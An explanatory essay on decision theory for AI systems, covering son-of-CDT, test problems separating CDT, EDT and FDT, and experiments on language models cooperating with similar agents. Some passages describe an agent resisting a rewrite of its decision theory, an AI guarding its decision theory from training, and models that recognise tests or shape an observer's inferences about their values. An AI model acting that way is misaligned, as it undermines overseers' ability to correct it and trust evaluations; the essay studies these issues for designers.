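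A designer could try to prevent the problem by starting with updateless CDT. Soares and Fallenstein show that this agent refuses ordinary blackmail, where its policy influences whether it is threatened. It still pays in retro blackmail, because it treats the behaviour of the researcher's copy of its original code as independent of its own.

The same blind spot can appear between copies. If someone copies a CDT agent on Sunday and both copies rewrite themselves as son of CDT on Monday, they will defect when they meet on Friday, because neither rewrite caused the other. Two copies made on Tuesday, after the rewrite, would cooperate. How much this matters depends on how many old copies exist and who has them. A developer might keep early versions of a private model secret, but anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights can keep its original code indefinitely.

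### Letting people make the change

Christiano's approval-directed agent lets people postpone the choice of a decision theory, because they can replace the agent's theory later. They don't have to judge the replacement by the agent's current theory, so the new theory need not preserve the causal reasoning the agent started with. An overseer could install a program that refuses to pay in the retro-blackmail case, and a researcher who foresaw the refusal would have no reason to release the virus.

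This works only if the agent allows the change and the overseer is willing to make it. In retro blackmail, a CDT agent that cares about its own money would resist the rewrite. *Decision Theory Guarding is Sufficient for Scheming* discusses more generally how an AI might protect its decision theory from training. An agent that cares only about approval has less reason to resist. Once the researcher has read the code, an overseer who follows CDT would see no more benefit in changing it than the agent does. A later correction also can't undo a payment or a binding agreement that the agent has already made.

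Christiano's approach therefore seems a good answer to the worry that a designer must settle decision theory before building anything. It leaves the decision to people with more time and information, but their standpoint will shape the successor.

### What commercial pressure would produce

AI companies also rewrite their models, and they have practical reasons to care how copies treat each other. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* doubted the need to worry about training that makes models defect, arguing that companies will have huge commercial incentives to make their AIs coordinate, at least with one another, and to prevent turf wars between them.

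Another commenter replied that these incentives would only lead companies to make AIs act like son of CDT. A company that trains a model causes all the model's later copies to behave as they do, so even a company that reasons purely by CDT gains when they cooperate. It has no similar incentive to make the model reason well about agents whose behaviour its training can't influence. The commenter's example was evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should help distant agents that reason as it does, because helping them is evidence that they will help in return.

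The first commenter answered that training a model not to defect against copies would probably also move it towards EDT, FDT or updateless decision theory, because these are the main theories supporting cooperation that the model already knows. Kimi's training seems to have had a similar effect in the opposite direction, since rewards for defecting also changed its answers about predictors. A model would be unlikely to learn Son of CDT, with its exception for earlier predictions.

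The other side replied that a model wouldn't have to learn the exception explicitly. A company could train it to consider each decision from its developer's perspective, which resembles choosing a policy at the time of training. If the developer reasons causally, the model would then act like son of CDT without having encountered the idea. A model might also learn to base its decisions on which choice its developer would score highly.

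The two sides are partly answering different questions. The reply about incentives seems right about what a company has reason to want, but rewarding cooperation between copies can't select exactly that behaviour, because EDT, FDT and son of CDT would all earn the reward. Kimi's results favour the broader change, though they come from one model trained to defect. The difference could matter when one company's model interacts with a rival's model trained on much of the same text. Neither company's training caused the other model to resemble its own, so a causal reasoner at either company would not see that resemblance as a reason to make its model cooperate. A model that had learned EDT or FDT might cooperate anyway.

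## How to tell which theory a system follows

A company that sees its model cooperate with copies of itself can't tell from this alone whether the model has learned EDT, FDT or something like son of CDT. To find out, the company needs to test the model on problems where the theories recommend different choices, and it needs to know what the model believes when it chooses.

### Five test problems

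Four of the five standard problems have already appeared. The fifth is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take the agent to the city only if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce payment, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

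Once the agent is in the city, paying can't cause the rescue and is no further evidence of it, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. An agent that foresees this can't honestly promise to pay, and it loses $990,000 on average. FDT recommends paying, and an agent that will pay loses $10,990 on average.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | Theory it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | CDT |
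| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | CDT |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain (disputed) | Smoke | EDT |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Both boxes | Both boxes | Leave the $1,000 | FDT |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | FDT |

Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker together identify all three theories, though no single row does. Taking both boxes and keeping the money fits CDT, taking one box and keeping the money fits EDT, and taking one box and paying fits FDT. The twin dilemma is still worth including because updateless CDT, like FDT, takes one box and pays the driver, but it defects against a copy.

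Most DTBench problems separate CDT from the other theories, so the benchmark barely distinguishes EDT from FDT. In a comment on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a DTBench developer says they consider FDT less well defined than EDT and CDT, and know of no case where FDT and updateless EDT unambiguously disagree. People also disagree about what the theories recommend in some proposed tests. When a commenter suggested asking whether to vote in an election, others disputed whether FDT favours voting more than CDT or EDT does.

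The hitchhiker problem also has a moral side, since the driver has saved the agent's life. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. A language model trained to be honest might pay for reasons unrelated to FDT. If it pays the driver but takes both transparent boxes, its values are a more likely explanation than FDT.

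Offering an agent information can also distinguish EDT from CDT and FDT. As noted earlier, an EDT agent declines a free look into the opaque box, and it would pay to avoid seeing the contents. A CDT agent has no reason to pay because it takes both boxes whether or not it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT never gives information a negative value.

### When EDT recommends defecting against a copy

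The verdicts in the table assume particular beliefs. For example, a CDT agent that suspects it is a simulation may take one box, as explained earlier. EDT's recommendation depends on what the agent believes about its own behaviour. An EDT agent that is certain it will take both boxes does so, because its formula can't evaluate the alternative.

Less extreme beliefs matter too. In the twin dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, let *c* be the probability with which the agent and its copy each cooperate. The agent may be unsure of *c*, and its own choice is then evidence about it. If *q* is the resulting probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*q* − 1 and defecting is worth 2*q*, but *q* may differ between the two choices:

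| Belief about *c* | *q* if it cooperates | *q* if it defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

EDT recommends cooperating in the first row and defecting in the other two. In general, an EDT agent cooperates when its choice changes *q* by more than one half. If *m* is the agent's average estimate of *c*, the change in *q* equals the variance of its estimate divided by *m*(1 − *m*). For the even spread in the second row, this is 1/12 divided by 1/4, or one third.

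A language model can't necessarily tell what its own *c* is. The Kimi experimenters compare this to guessing how often one plays paper in rock-paper-scissors. But a designer can measure *c* by running the model many times, and this suggests a test that separates all three theories within the twin dilemma:

- A CDT agent defects whether or not it knows its own cooperation rate.
- An EDT agent that thinks its rate is close to 0 or 1 cooperates at first, and defects once it learns the exact rate.
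- An FDT agent that chooses one policy for all its copies cooperates in both cases.

The test has two weaknesses. The designer measured the rate before telling the model about it, so a careful agent might doubt that the figure still applies. The test also can't distinguish an updateless EDT agent from an FDT agent.

### The tickle defence

The tickle defence is the idea that self-knowledge can bring EDT into line with CDT. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains the name with an agent that feels a tickle in its little finger whenever the predictor has filled the opaque box. Once the agent has checked for the tickle, its own choice gives it no further information about the box, so under EDT it should take both boxes. The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a rational agent always has a substitute for the tickle in its knowledge of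 its own beliefs and desires, because whatever the predictor detected must influence the choice through those beliefs and desires.

Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation may never get that far. An EDT agent's choice may give it less evidence about the box's contents as it grows surer what it will choose. Such an agent leans towards taking one box and becomes surer that it will, until its choice gives it almost no evidence about the contents. Taking two boxes then looks better, which makes the agent less sure that it will take one. It can get stuck there, nearly certain of taking one box.

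Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions by letting the correlation between the agent's choice and the boxes' contents fade as the agent deliberates, even if the agent is still undecided. From almost any starting point, the agent then ends up taking both boxes. Huttegger says the theories still conflict when an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective.

How much self-knowledge it takes to change EDT's recommendation depends on the payoffs. With the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking one box if doing so raises the chance that the box is full by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the twin dilemma, it recommends cooperating only if doing so raises the chance that the copy cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. An EDT agent that starts with an even spread of beliefs about how likely it is to make each choice therefore defects against its copy, but takes one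 box if the predictor knows only those likelihoods. Someone who saw both choices could easily mistake it for an updateless CDT agent.

The defence also makes the smoking lesion a weaker test, because EDT may then recommend both smoking and taking one box, as FDT does. *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card* reports Yudkowsky's suggestion that choosing both could reveal a leaning towards FDT. Choosing both counts against CDT, but it is weaker evidence against EDT.

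### What behaviour alone can't settle

More observations don't necessarily solve the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer what the person values. They describe the person with a reward function, which states the values, and a planner, which turns values into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three explanations always fit:

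- The person values nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks whatever has the highest reward.
- The person dislikes doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks whatever has the lowest reward.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these three are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the values and the planner of a sensible explanation also adds little complexity. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs assumptions that observation can't provide.

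A decision theory is part of a planner, so a wrong guess about an agent's theory can lead to a wrong guess about its values. *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* gives the example of an observer who assumes that everyone follows CDT and so, on seeing an agent take one box, concludes that it dislikes money. Adding the option of taking nothing rules out a complete reversal of the agent's values, but it doesn't show that the agent wants as much money as possible.

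The theorem applies only partly to a designer testing an AI. The designer may have set the system's goal, and is usually comparing a few theories, not every possible planner. If an agent wants money, believes the description of Newcomb's problem and takes one box, it isn't following CDT. But the designer also has to work out the agent's beliefs, which Mindermann and Armstrong don't treat as a separate unknown. A CDT agent that thinks it may be a simulation can behave just like an EDT agent that doesn't think so.

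This problem is less serious if the designer only wants to know which theory the system effectively follows across a stated class of problems, because two explanations that predict the same choices throughout that class are equally good for that purpose. The difference between them matters outside the class, for instance when the agent learns that it is not a simulation.

### Four kinds of check

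| Check | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the algorithm | What the system must do, or where learning can end up | Depends on assumptions about the environment |
| Questions | What the system understands and endorses | Answers may follow the wording or the questioner |
| Choices with real stakes | What the system does | The system's beliefs may be unclear |
| Retraining with altered rewards | Which choices and opinions change together | Changes the system |

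A proof covers cases that nobody has tested, but its conclusion can depend on its assumptions. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the same Q-learner takes one box if the predictor foresees each action and both boxes if the predictor knows only the probability of each action. Proofs about a training algorithm are also little help in predicting how a large language model will behave in situations unlike its training.

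Asking a model questions is easy and can distinguish misunderstanding from disagreement. The next step is to test whether the model acts on its answers. A commenter on the Kimi experiment asked for a behavioural counterpart to DTBench and predicted that frontier models would choose in line with their stated preference for FDT.

Designers can stage some of these choices honestly because they can run the model as often as they like. In the hitchhiker problem, for example, the driver can be a program that runs the scene in the city many times to estimate how often the model pays. Real stakes are harder to provide, because a model loses nothing when it fails to earn points in a prompt. A better test might use something the model needs for its task, such as computing time.

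Retraining can show whether different choices share a cause. Training Kimi against copies also changed its answers about predictors, which suggests that its choices with copies and its answers about predictors had some cause in common. A designer could train one copy of a model on individual rewards and another on pooled rewards, then give both the same new problems. This would show how easily the model's theory changes, but not which theory the original model would follow in a new situation.

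### Telling models how similar their opponent is

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, varied the belief that matters most in the twin dilemma. They told nine language models to maximise their own points in a single prisoner's dilemma, and said that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to theirs. The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and they sampled each model ten times at each level. The points existed only in the prompt, and each payoff was one point higher than in the version above, so a model received 3, 2, 1 or 0.

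When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With the percentage included:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of samples, and not at all above that.
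- GPT-4o chose more or less at random, with cooperation rising slowly.

The behaviour of the first six models resembles an EDT calculation, though the threshold for cooperating depends on what "80% similar" means. If it means that the other agent copies the model's choice 80% of the time and otherwise decides independently, EDT recommends cooperating above 50% similarity. If it means that the two choices match 80% of the time and differ otherwise, the threshold is 75%. Models used both readings in their reasoning. In one response at 80% similarity, Haiku valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4, which follows from the second reading.

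Changing the payoffs gave better evidence that models were doing such calculations. When mutual cooperation paid 5 or 10 points instead of 2, the threshold on the first reading fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then reached nearly full cooperation at 10% to 30% similarity. Multiplying every payoff by the same number, which doesn't change the threshold, made no real difference. Gemini's switch from defecting to cooperating also became sharper when it reasoned for longer.

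Kindness doesn't seem to explain the cooperation. Kundu and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. In all the models examined, the reasoning relied heavily on maximising the model's own points and rarely mentioned the total for both players. Arguments that similar agents will reach the same decision became more common as the percentage rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses.

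Other results fit EDT poorly. The experimenters told models that the score came from a particular test, such as a set of Newcomb-like problems, a set of moral dilemmas or a questionnaire on everyday interests. Agreement on Newcomb-like problems ought to be much better evidence about a prisoner's dilemma than shared everyday interests, yet the choice of test made little difference. Gemini and Haiku even responded to scores based on random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored those random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

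The models' choices also depended on the wording and the type of game. When the prompt described how different the agents were, rather than how similar, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Haiku always defected. Kundu and colleagues calculate that the threshold is again 50% in a three-player game where each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% similarity, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Haiku never contributed. So a model can match EDT in one kind of dilemma but not in another that calls for the same reasoning.

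The study doesn't distinguish EDT from FDT, since both can recommend cooperating with a similar enough agent. GPT-5.4 mini's choices and reasoning both fit CDT. Even at 100% similarity, its reasoning was that defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both players would defect. These results don't show how the model would choose in Newcomb's problem.

### Stated theories, enacted theories and recognised tests

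A model can state one decision theory and act on another. It may have learned to give answers that people reward, or it may endorse a theory but not apply it when a problem looks like ordinary work. Its answer may also be tailored to what the questioner seems to want. A commenter on the Kimi experiment notes that FDT is a niche topic, so anyone who brings it up is probably a fan. Test designers can reduce this tailoring by describing a choice without naming any theory.

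A model can recognise a test even when the problem is disguised. In one response to a training prompt, given before training began, Kimi reasoned that many such puzzles are "designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy". Its decision to cooperate may therefore have been partly a guess about the intended answer.

Recognizing a test can also change what a theory recommends. A model that doubts the other player exists may think it has no copy to cooperate with. An FDT agent may also care what the observer will do with the result. *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* describes an agent that knows an observer will infer its values from its choice and later act on them. If the observer assumes CDT and has enough to offer, the agent does better by taking both boxes, because the observer will then conclude that it values money.

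Deceiving models about these situations may make later tests less reliable, and Kundu and colleagues warn that publicising such manipulations could do this as models become familiar with them. Where possible, it is safer to use real copies and predictors that actually predict.

A language model may also have no single theory to find, only many possible characters with different views, which was one explanation for Kimi's contradictory answers. Haiku's behaviour is consistent with this. At 80% similarity, some of its responses calculated expected points and cooperated, while others argued that defection was the dominant strategy. When the prompt named a source for the similarity score, Haiku's cooperation no longer collapsed at the highest similarity levels. A test result therefore describes a model together with a prompt and a role, and reporting how often the model's choices match each theory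 is more accurate than naming one theory for the model.

### A procedure for designers

A designer could combine these checks as follows:

1. State the class of problems that matters, such as copies of one model dividing up a task or negotiating with a rival company's model.
2. Work out what the code or training algorithm implies for that class, including whether predictors can foresee single actions or only probabilities.
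3. Fix the system's goal, check that it understands each scenario, and ask separately how likely it thinks it is that the copy will match its choice, that it is a simulation, and that the situation is real.
4. Test it on Newcomb's problem, the twin dilemma, the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes. Include controls with an unrelated opponent or a meaningless similarity score.
5. Change the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and check whether the choices switch where each theory says they should.
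6. Repeat the tests with different wordings and roles, without naming any theory, and record how often the choices fit each one.
7. Place similar choices in ordinary work, with real copies and real costs, and compare the results with the system's stated views.
8. Retrain separate copies with different rewards and repeat the tests, keeping the original unchanged.

If the system is a small program with a known model of the world, the second step may be enough. For a language model, the steps that vary a belief or a payoff are probably the most informative, because a memorised answer to a famous problem won't change at the right threshold.

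The procedure would often rule out CDT, or show that a system follows no theory consistently. It probably wouldn't separate FDT from updateless EDT, since even specialists struggle to name a problem on which the two theories clearly disagree. It also couldn't guarantee that the system would choose the same way in problems outside the stated class, or after it had rewritten itself. If a system recognises every test and behaves differently when it thinks the consequences are real, more tests of the same kind won't reveal which theory it follows in those cases.
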